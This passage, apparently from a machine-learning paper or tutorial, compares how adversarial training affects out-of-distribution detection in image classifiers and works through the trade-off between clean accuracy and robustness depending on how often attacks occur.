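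SaGD's results show how much the training attack can affect detection on unattacked inputs. On these inputs, the network trained on PGD had an FPR95 of 86.64%, compared with 22.84% for the one trained without attacks and 22.46% for the one trained on Jitter. The PGD-trained network also failed against PGD, so its high FPR95 is probably due more to that training run than to PGD training in general.

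Setting every detector to 95% ID coverage can also hide a loss of accuracy on the accepted images. Suppose the defended and undefended systems both accept 950 of 1,000 digits, but the undefended classifier is right on 98% of those and the defended one on 94%. The defence adds 38 wrong answers, none of which appears in a table of OOD coverage, so the table needs a separate column for clean accuracy on the accepted images.

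Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $q$ of OOD inputs comes from an attacker, the system accepts

$$(1-q)\,C_{\text{plain}} + q\,C_{\text{attacked}}$$

of them overall. In the invented table, the undefended detector accepts 3% of plain clothing images and 93% of those for which the attacker can try every method. The version tuned on L2 PGD accepts 5% and 44%. The two totals are equal when $3 + 90q = 5 + 39q$, which gives $q \approx 0.04$. If fewer than about 4% of unfamiliar inputs come from an attacker, the undefended detector makes fewer mistakes. An operator might still prefer the defended one, because an attacker can choose the inputs on which a mistake does the most harm.
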